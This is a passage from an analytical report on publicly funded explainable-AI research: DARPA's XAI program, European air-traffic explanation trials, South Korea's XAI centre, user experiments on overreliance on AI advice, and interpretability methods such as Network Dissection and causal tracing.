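The American Epilepsy Society and the Epilepsy Foundation supported the original 2HELPS2B study. Rudin also had funding from the National Science Foundation and DARPA at the time, and later from the National Institutes of Health. The XAI program cannot have started the work, which began in 2016, and Duke led none of the program's 11 teams. DARPA knew of this line of research, because its 2016 call cited a method for learning short rule lists that Rudin had helped invent.

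The developers of 2HELPS2B wanted to help doctors judge seizure risk, and a score that doctors could add up by hand suited the job. They wanted doctors to use it but did not rely on the adoption argument, since they had no opaque seizure model that doctors were refusing to trust. Companies paid for much of the other work, including Microsoft's additive models and IBM's winning entry. Rudin thought public and charitable money mattered because a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to publish a formula that anyone can use for free.

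## Explanation programs in Europe and South Korea

The XAI program may have put few explanations into use because of something specific to DARPA, such as its willingness to fund risky research. Two other publicly funded efforts offer a comparison, because they were also based on the expectation that explanations would make people more willing to rely on AI. In Europe, researchers tested explanations on air traffic controllers. South Korea funded a national project whose leader also runs an AI company.

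### MAHALO: match the controller or explain the advice?

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. When two aircraft are on course to come closer than that, which controllers call a conflict, software could recommend that one of them turn. The controller would still have to decide, often quickly, whether to follow the advice.

Two projects on automated advice for air traffic controllers ran under SESAR, the EU's partnership with the aviation industry to modernise air traffic management. One of them, MAHALO, studied whether a system should imitate the controller or make itself understandable, according to CORDIS, the EU's research project database. In the project's final report on CORDIS, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the researchers acknowledged that they had begun by implicitly assuming that transparency fosters understanding, acceptance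 and agreement.

The main experiment involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, describe how it worked:

1. Each controller solved 36 simulated conflicts without help.
2. The researchers used the solutions to prepare personal advice, which imitated that controller, and group advice, which imitated the controllers as a whole. A separate "optimal" system ignored their habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.
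3. Four to six weeks later, the controllers worked through 18 short simulations. These covered two traffic situations, each with every combination of the three kinds of advice and three displays.

The plainest display showed only a line for the recommended heading. The middle one added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The fullest also had a written explanation, which included the system's target distance between the two aircraft.

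Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advice that came with more information. They found no significant overall effect of the display, and the observed difference was in the opposite direction. They had usable data from only 18 people in Italy and 14 in Sweden, and analysed the two groups separately, so they could easily have missed a small effect. They also tested acceptance across all nine combinations of advice and display at once, which doesn't isolate the effect of the display. The result is therefore weak evidence that explanations have no effect, but it does not support the assumption that they increase acceptance.

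A further analysis suggests that this was because most controllers have a preferred safety margin, and the fuller displays revealed the system's target margin. In one Italian simulation, the optimal system's target was 7.7 nautical miles. With the fullest display, controllers whose usual margin was close to that typically left the separation unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 miles. As displays gave more information, the first group tended to stay as positive or become more so, while the others tended to become less positive.

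The comparison needs repeating because the researchers chose it after noticing a pattern in the controllers' margins, and each Italian group had only nine people. But the result makes sense, since an explanation that shows people what a system is trying to do also shows them when they disagree with it. Westin and colleagues concluded that transparency should help a controller make an informed decision about the advice, and that better understanding need not increase acceptance.

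### Was matching any better?

The kind of advice affected the controllers' responses, but not consistently. Of the kinds of advice tested, controllers agreed least with the optimal advice in one Swedish simulation and most with it in one Italian simulation. When controllers in the Italian simulation used the plainest display, they rated the optimal advice as more like their own solution than the advice meant to imitate them.

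The personal advice probably imitated each controller poorly. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they built the personal versions from patterns in each controller's solutions. They had only six solutions per controller for each traffic situation, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way every time. An earlier project, MUFASA, avoided this problem by showing 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions. The controllers accepted these replays more often than other advice and responded faster.

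No trained model produced the personal advice, so its explanations could describe the recommended manoeuvre accurately but could not reveal a model's reasoning. MAHALO mostly tested whether controllers wanted to know more about a recommendation, which is a narrower question than whether they wanted to understand an AI system.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the partnership, lists lower perceived workload among MAHALO's benefits, but the experiment supports this only weakly. Workload ratings differed significantly in only one of the four simulations, and the difference came from the kind of advice, not the explanations. Even in that simulation, no two kinds of advice differed significantly from each other.

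### ARTIMATION: experts who preferred no explanation

The other project, ARTIMATION, ran from January 2021 to December 2022 and cost €999,375, all of it from the EU, according to CORDIS's *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*. Shahina Begum, one of the project's leaders, made the adoption argument explicitly in CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI*, where she described the approach as making AI "more acceptable, by making it more explainable".

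The team built one tool to predict take-off delays and another to resolve air traffic conflicts. The delay tool's explanation methods included LIME and SHAP. Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested the conflict tool on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to start work as controllers (*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*).

The tool used a genetic algorithm, which improves a collection of possible solutions by trial and error. Each solution is a set of flight paths. The algorithm scores it on how long any conflict lasts, how long the paths are and how many turns the controller would have to order. It keeps mostly the best solutions, combines and alters them, and repeats the process. The researchers presented the final answer in three ways:

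- **Black box:** the recommended paths and instructions, with no explanation.
- **Heat map:** the same recommendation, with green areas where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would come too close to another.
- **Storyboard:** a series of pictures showing the solution step by step, a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller waited too long.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of these displays for up to a minute, drew the solution they would choose and answered questions.

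| | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' understanding of how the advice arose (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Students' understanding of how the advice arose (out of 5) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Experts who preferred it | 11 of 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Students who preferred it for future use | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The explanations did not make people feel they understood the advice better. Across the whole group, the black box scored significantly higher for understanding than the storyboard, though not all the differences between displays were statistically significant. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. The students' views are less clear than the table suggests, because Hurter and colleagues also report that students generally favoured the heat map in interviews and liked its colours.

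The experts said the black box was simpler and let them decide faster. They tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the software's, so an explanation gave them more to check. Some worried that studying the explanation would leave them "out of the loop" while the traffic kept moving, and that the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen.

The experts may have preferred the black box because it looked most like the tools they already used. Unfaithful explanations are an unlikely reason, since the heat map came from flight paths the algorithm had tried and was a fairly direct, if smoothed, record of the search. Longer training might have changed the experts' minds, but they would still have had less time to act.

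Hurter and colleagues recommended leaving out explanations when a controller has to decide quickly. They thought explanations would be more useful for training controllers, checking the system during development, and investigating unexpected behaviour afterwards. In all three, people have time to study an explanation, as the gamers did in Oregon State's review process.

### An opposite result from the same test

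*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, reached a much more favourable conclusion. The number, ages and jobs of the participants match those in the earlier paper, so both papers almost certainly report the same experiment. The new analysis left out the storyboard and compared only the heat map with the black box.

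Cartocci and colleagues measured workload from the brain's electrical activity, using the ratio of one rhythm's strength at the front of the head to another's further back. They reported that the heat map reduced workload (*p* = 0.034) and made both experts and students more willing to use the tool (*p* = 0.048). Participants' ratings of how the tool would affect their work did not differ significantly between displays.

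The finding about willingness is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Both papers combined answers to the same two questions, whether people wanted to use the tool in future and whether they liked its interface. Hurter and colleagues found that the black box scored significantly higher than the heat map (*p* = 0.033), and Cartocci and colleagues found the reverse. Leaving out the storyboard might change how strong the evidence is, but it should not change which of the other two displays scored higher. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the stated preference of all 11 experts is the more reliable guide to what experienced controllers wanted.

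The workload result may be real, since people can dislike a display that makes their task easier. But Cartocci and colleagues call their results exploratory, and neither paper reports whether explanations led controllers to choose safer or more efficient solutions.

### No sign of operational use

Both European projects are at step 1 of the adoption scale. Controllers saw explanations in simulators, but step 4 requires a system in service. The final ARTIMATION report on CORDIS describes the two tools as proof-of-concept prototypes that showed "operational feasibility and partial trust". It also says the project reduced training time, which Hurter and colleagues' experiment did not measure.

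More research followed ARTIMATION. CORDIS's *Catching up with ARTIMATION* lists new papers, a grant from Sweden's innovation agency and another EU project, TRUSTY, on remotely operated control towers. Mobyen Uddin Ahmed, a professor at the university that coordinated ARTIMATION, called the EU's support crucial. That is a recipient's judgment, but the money probably did make the experiments possible, because air traffic controllers are hard to recruit and MAHALO needed the same people twice. As with DARPA's program, user tests may be the result that depended most on the funding.

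Stefano Bonelli, MAHALO's coordinator, explained the lack of deployment in CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*. Bonelli said current AI models were not accurate enough for aviation's safety standards. Even an accurate model would need certification, and nobody could practically inspect each of a neural network's thousands of parameters. Bonelli also thought controllers would not use a system they did not trust. If Bonelli is right, a better explanation on the controller's screen would not have removed the first two obstacles.

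Explanations could still help with certification. The EU's aviation safety agency treats explainability as part of trustworthy AI. Its definition, which Cartocci and colleagues quote, requires information at the right level of detail and with "appropriate timing". An airline regulator might therefore want a detailed explanation before approving a system, while the controller using it wants only the recommended heading.

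The European Research Council chooses projects for their scientific excellence, so its XAI grant, led by the computer scientist Fosca Giannotti in Pisa, could reasonably be expected to produce new methods and a better understanding of explanation. A lack of deployed products would count against it much less than against ARTIMATION, which aimed to make AI more acceptable to controllers.

### South Korea's national project

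The Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) announced South Korea's project in August 2017 (*UNIST Embarks on Developing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, R&D World, 2017), three months after DARPA's program was due to start. Korea Biomedical Review reported that the government planned to spend about 15 billion won ($13.7 million) over five years because AI's inability to explain its decisions made it less reliable in areas such as medical diagnosis, military planning and stock prediction. Jaesik Choi, then at UNIST, led a team that included researchers from other universities.

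The project shared its aim as well as its timing with DARPA's program. Choi later became director of the Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center at KAIST, a leading science university. Choi's *Welcome to XAIC* gives the center's goal as helping users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, which matches the aim in DARPA's 2016 call word for word. The Korean project is therefore a useful test of whether another country could get more from the same idea, but not evidence that a second government reached the idea independently.

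KAIST announced that the science ministry had chosen the center for another project, worth 13 billion won over 57 months, to develop a "plug and play" explanation platform. That is about $12 million at the earlier exchange rate, which would bring the two projects' total to roughly $26 million. The second grant shows that the ministry still wanted the research, but not that anyone outside the laboratory was using it.

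On its *XAI Center* page, KAIST's center claims to contribute highly to medicine and finance, where AI offers large benefits but carries high risks without explainability. The only source for this claim is the center itself, which received the funding. A diagram in Choi (2025), in *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, shows a plan for financial and medical partners to supply data and evaluate the technology, and for interested companies then to commercialise it, but it does not show whether any sales followed.

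### INEEJI and KakaoBank

According to Choi's KAIST page, Choi is also chief executive of INEEJI, an AI company that the government has certified under its national strategic technology scheme. Certification may help a company win business, but it does not identify a customer. Because Choi directs the publicly funded center and runs the company, Choi's word alone cannot confirm a deployment. A customer's statement describing what it bought and who uses it would be better evidence.

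The customer's description would matter because explanation and prediction are easy to sell together. Suppose a factory buys software that forecasts furnace temperature and lists the inputs behind each forecast. If the forecasts save fuel, the factory may renew its contract even if nobody reads the lists. Counting that sale as a success for explainable AI would require evidence that the explanations mattered, such as engineers using them to find a faulty sensor. Choi's public account of INEEJI doesn't establish whether its customers wanted the explanations or the predictions.

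Early in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Connect AI and Human*, a joint presentation for KAIST and INEEJI, Choi argued for the technology by citing European data protection rules and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The crash is an awkward example because, according to the same slide, the safety driver was watching a television show, so an explanation on the dashboard would hardly have helped.

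The most convincing sign of demand in South Korea is that KakaoBank funded a project specifically on explanation algorithms for finance. AlphaGalileo's *KAIST-KakaoBank Speeds Up 'Explainable AI' by 11 Times* describes the resulting work, a faster way to compute explanations that three of the bank's employees developed with Choi and other KAIST researchers. The science ministry also supported the work.

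Speed also matters to a bank, since some of the organizations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had found explanation methods too slow to run while a customer waited. But the collaboration produced a research paper, and faster computation does not make an explanation more faithful. The collaboration would rate higher on the adoption scale if KakaoBank reported that its developers, loan staff or customers were using the explanations.

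## Experiments on whether explanations improve human decisions

KakaoBank's loan staff could use explanations without making better loans. The adoption argument holds only if explanations help people trust advice appropriately, but they may instead lead people to accept wrong advice more often, which is called overreliance.

### Separating better judgment from more agreement

An experiment can tell the two apart by measuring performance in four conditions:

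- a person works alone
- the AI works alone
- a person sees the AI's advice without an explanation
- a person sees the same advice with an explanation

The difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. The two solo scores show whether the pair is worth having, since an organisation that cared only about accuracy would use the human or the AI alone unless the pair did better than both. Researchers also have to score the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong.

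Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 loan applications and is right on 80. Without explanations, loan officers accept 70% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. With explanations, they might become more agreeable or more discerning:

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations: accept 70% of all advice | 56 | 14 | 62 |
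| Persuasive explanations: accept 90% of all advice | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Informative explanations: accept 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice | 72 | 6 | 86 |

With the persuasive explanations, the officers agree with the AI in 90 cases instead of 70, and the number of AI errors they accept rises from 14 to 18. Correct decisions still increase from 62 to 74 because the AI is usually right. But the officers are no better at telling good advice from bad, and they would have made more correct decisions by accepting all of it. If the AI were right on only 40 applications, the same rise in agreement would reduce correct decisions from 46 to 42. Only the informative explanations make the officers and the AI together more accurate than the AI alone.

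Judging people by how often they accept wrong advice can be unfair if they had no way of detecting the errors. An officer who cannot check an application, but knows that the AI is usually right, may reasonably accept its advice even when it turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) therefore distinguishes between judging people's reliance by its outcome and by their strategy. Even so, if explanations raise the acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, they have not helped people decide which advice to doubt.

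### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Many studies that seem to show that explanations improve decisions can't rule out that the explanations simply persuaded people to agree with the AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) lists eight studies in which explanations helped people perform better, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI with 87.0%, and the two together with 74.6%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

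Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers on the review tasks earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, so copying the AI's answers would not earn it.

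Some workers saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, such as words in a review that LIME had identified as important, or a short written argument for an answer to a logic question. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% with an explanation as well. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either the person or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve their performance.

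On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there unaided, which may have taught them to be careful.

Workers judging beer reviews were no more accurate when one of the researchers had chosen the highlighted phrases than when the AI had, though more of them found the explanations useful (53% compared with 38%). In a sample of written comments, 42% of workers mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning. The researchers also tried showing the argument for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but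 their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### A readable model that hid its mistakes

Faithful explanations can also make errors harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. They published their hypotheses before collecting the data.

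In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw its formula, while others saw a black box. The model had two versions. One used eight features, and the other used only floor space and bathrooms, adding $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. Both gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

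People who saw the simple formula were best at predicting the model's output. They also reported more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. Researchers relying only on a trust questionnaire would have counted the formula as a success, although it made no difference to people's decisions.

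The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the model's price, which was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment with prices reduced to typical US levels had the same result.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. The researchers measured how far they then moved towards its prediction, using a quantity called weight of advice:

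|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *u*₂ is the final one and *m* is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave similar weight to predictions from the simple readable model and the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the model's formula did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes.

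Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned some people that the apartment was unusual, and this essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. A lender using a readable model could likewise ask staff for their own judgment first and flag unusual applicants.

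The formula was still useful to the researchers, who had read it to work out which apartments the model would misprice. Caruana and colleagues had found the asthma problem similarly, by studying a whole model without time pressure. A person who has to price one apartment after another has a different task and may do it better with less to read.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested whether clinicians would reject a bad model if its explanations made the fault obvious. Their experiment, which The Hospitalist describes, involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each worked through nine cases of acute respiratory failure online and assessed whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, six with predictions from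 standard or deliberately biased models, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

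*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The heat maps could correctly show that a model was using irrelevant signs, such as low bone density, so a clinician who understood them should have ignored its prediction. But clinicians who saw heat maps lost only about two points less accuracy than those who didn't.

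Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice the model's bias. Perhaps they didn't know that a model can use bone density as a clue to age, and took the highlighted areas for noise. Training might help, as coaching helped the gamers in Oregon State's experiments. But a hospital could protect patients more reliably by testing the model for bias before any clinician used it.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

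Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI when they make its answers easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will skip it and accept the AI's answer.

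The experiment used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people did alone in pilot tests. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the main comparison, with 340 online workers, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance and people chose the right exit more often. In a large maze, following a coloured line until it hits a wall is quicker than solving the maze. In further experiments, explanations that were easier to follow than a list of directions such as "left, up, right" reduced overreliance more. Overreliance also fell when people could earn more for correct answers.

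These were ideal explanations, because the researchers had made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A list of SHAP scores doesn't show such mistakes. A loan officer can see that debt counted heavily against an applicant, but can't use the score to check whether the applicant will default. Fok argues that an explanation is useful for a decision only if it helps a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method. This argument is too pessimistic about debugging, where an explanation can help without showing whether any single answer is right, but it fits the experiments on individual decisions well.

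### Factory workers and radiologists

The best result for explanations in professional work comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 employees to find faults in pictures of 200 circuit boards. All saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score, and about half also saw a heat map of suspected faults. In a second study, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without heat maps.

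The accuracy figures below are averages of the scores on normal and abnormal images, so that the many normal ones do not dominate.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right advice accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

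The factory result supports the argument for adoption. Workers with heat maps accepted more of the AI's correct advice and less of its wrong advice than workers without them, and took no longer to decide. Their average accuracy was slightly higher than the AI's 95.6%.

The radiologists also became more accurate, but they accepted more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect, as in the example of the persuasive explanations. They found no more lesions than colleagues without heat maps, and their accuracy improved because they raised fewer false alarms. This spares some patients unnecessary scans, but it isn't evidence that the heat maps helped radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes.

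The figures for wrong advice may be unreliable in both studies, because the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. A few unusually easy or difficult images could therefore have changed these figures substantially.

The heat map probably helped in the factory because it made the AI's answer easy to check. Workers could compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless board and see whether a component was missing. The heat map also showed them where to look, which the score did not. Senoner and colleagues did not compare it with a simple box around the suspected fault, so the workers may have benefited from knowing the location and not from any insight into the AI's reasoning. The distinction hardly matters to a factory manager, but a funder of explanation research should want to know whether an ordinary fault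 detector would work as well.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, so it matters more whether an explanation informs people or merely persuades them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases with scans. A control group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4, released in 2023, in one of three formats.

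| Format of the advice | GPT-4's first answer correct | Doctors' gain over the control group | Wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain, which was 7.2 points higher than the gain from a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Doctors accepted wrong diagnoses almost equally often with and without the reasoning (last column). This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors.

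Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. The researchers tried to remove this effect by keeping only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Among these cases, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer statistically significant, but the restriction also removed cases where the advice mattered most. A separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. A cleaner experiment would fix the diagnosis for each case and change only the explanation.

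Links to sources may be more useful than reasons, because people can follow them to check an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers and increased it on correct ones. The researchers expect this benefit to disappear if the sources are irrelevant or the links are broken. People also took inconsistencies within an explanation as a sign that the answer might be unreliable.

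Access to a good model does not guarantee good decisions, with or without explanations. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* describes an experiment in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases. Those with ChatGPT had a median score of 76, compared with 74 for those using conventional resources, while ChatGPT alone scored about 92. The experiment did not test explanations, but the physicians with ChatGPT could have asked it for its reasons.

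### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

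Vaccaro and colleagues found that human–AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and confidence displays.

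That advice may go too far. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the researchers had too few experiments to test whether explanations worked better with some kinds of AI than others. An average near zero could combine explanations that help, like the highlighted path in a large maze, with others that mislead. But the average is good evidence that a funder can't assume adding an explanation will improve decisions.

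The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, pairs did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, pairs did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

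This is a problem for the adoption argument, which applies most naturally to systems that are very accurate but hard to understand, because people are least likely to catch those systems' mistakes. There may still be legal or ethical reasons to leave the final decision to a person, but then the explanation has to do more than make that person comfortable agreeing with the system.

### Online workers and professionals

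Much of this evidence comes from online workers doing short tasks for a few dollars. Workers in the apartment studies received a fixed fee of $1.00 to $2.50, so they lost no money by being careless. A doctor has more reason to check the AI's advice, and the maze experiments suggest that higher stakes reduce overreliance. But a doctor may have less time and may not find out for weeks whether a diagnosis was right, whereas Bansal and colleagues told workers immediately after each answer.

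Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers. Heat maps raised their accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. Online workers can therefore be a reasonable substitute when a task depends mainly on looking carefully, but they are a poor one when using the explanation takes professional knowledge, such as knowing where pneumonia appears on an X-ray. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant overall, but warned that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how organisations use AI.

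The biased model misled clinicians despite their professional experience, and expert air traffic controllers preferred advice without explanations. The use of low-paid online workers therefore does not fully explain the disappointing results. But the studies of professionals also have limits. Jabbour's clinicians were younger than average and answered a web survey, and faults appeared in 14% of the pictures the Siemens employees saw, far more often than in their normal work.

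Short experiments also can't show what happens after someone has used a system for months. People might learn which explanations deserve attention, or they might stop reading them. An employer that already shows explanations to its staff could test the long-term effect by hiding them in a random share of cases and comparing the decisions. Better decisions with explanations would be evidence for step 5 of the adoption scale.

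## From labelling neurons to today's interpretability research

The researchers in those experiments showed explanations to people who had a decision to make. The XAI program also supported research into what the individual parts of a neural network respond to, which did not involve such users. Studying the inside of a model has since become its own field, with teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so this research may have been the program's most lasting result, depending on how much of it DARPA made possible.

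### Naming what a neuron detects

The work in question is Network Dissection, a method for labelling the filters in an image network, which researchers also call units or neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to label thousands of units without asking people to study each one. They assembled pictures in which people had already marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and kitchens. The method then treats each unit as follows:

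1. Run the network on every picture and record how strongly the unit responds at each position.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. Enlarge its map to the size of the picture and mark the area above that level.
3. Compare the marked area with the area that people labelled for each concept.
4. Give the unit the name of the concept that overlaps most, provided the overlap is above 4%.

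The overlap score is called intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

*M* is the area the unit marks, *L* is the area people labelled, and the sums cover all the relevant pictures. If a unit marks 30 pixels, a lamp covers 50 and they share 20, the score is 20 / 60, or 33%. High scores are often impossible because a unit marks so little of the pictures, so the 4% threshold is less lenient than it looks. If a concept filled 5% of the total area and a unit marked 0.5%, all inside the concept, the unit would score only 10%.

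Online workers then checked the labels for AlexNet, an early image network. They could make sense of 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer and accepted the method's label for 71% of those, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues' *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the paper, reported that 36 of the 57 readable units in the first layer detected colours, while 114 of the 194 in the last detected objects. The method can choose only from its list of concepts, so it sometimes picked a near miss, such as "chequered" for a unit that people thought detected windows.

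An earlier paper had found that single units were no more meaningful than random mixtures of them. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units with 256 random mixtures that a later step could undo, so every prediction stayed the same. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Training had produced units that matched recognisable concepts, although nothing in the training required this. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and still differ greatly in how readable their parts are.

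### Switching units off

A label describes what a unit responds to, but the network might not use that unit for anything important. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) by forcing units to output zero. Their network recognised 365 kinds of scene and had 512 units in its last convolutional layer. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, trees and houses.

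| Units left on | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, so without those 20 units the network could barely recognise a ski resort. Its accuracy across all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The same pattern held for the other kinds of scene.

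This is much better evidence of faithfulness than a heat map that looks right, because the researchers changed the calculation and watched the result. It still doesn't prove that "snow" fully describes the unit. The network's "airplane" unit, for example, scored 85.6% at separating aircraft from other objects in a new set of pictures, which is good, but the label is still wrong in many cases.

*GAN Dissection* (2018) had shown that units can also be switched off in networks that create pictures. In a network that drew churches, switching off units linked to trees removed trees and left the buildings. The 2020 paper reported that the network also filled in the walls that the trees had hidden.

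### What DARPA paid for

DARPA presented Network Dissection as part of its explainable AI (XAI) program, and ACM's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, an outline of a 2019 keynote on the program, lists it among the topics. However, only the extended version of the paper, from November 2017, credits the program. The original appeared that April, a month before the program's teams started work, and credits the National Science Foundation, a fellowship sponsored by the Defense Department's basic research office, and several companies, including Toyota, Google and Amazon.

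The researchers worked at MIT, which was part of the Raytheon BBN team. That team matched neurons to concepts, an idea for which Gunning and Aha cited a 2015 paper by Zhou and others. As with Grad-CAM, DARPA helped to extend a promising line of research that was already under way.

### Finding a fact in a language model

David Bau, who led the 2017 and 2020 papers, went on to study language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model keeps a fact such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. They used a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

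1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal activations, the numbers each layer produces. The model should predict "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one recorded activation and see how much of the probability comes back.

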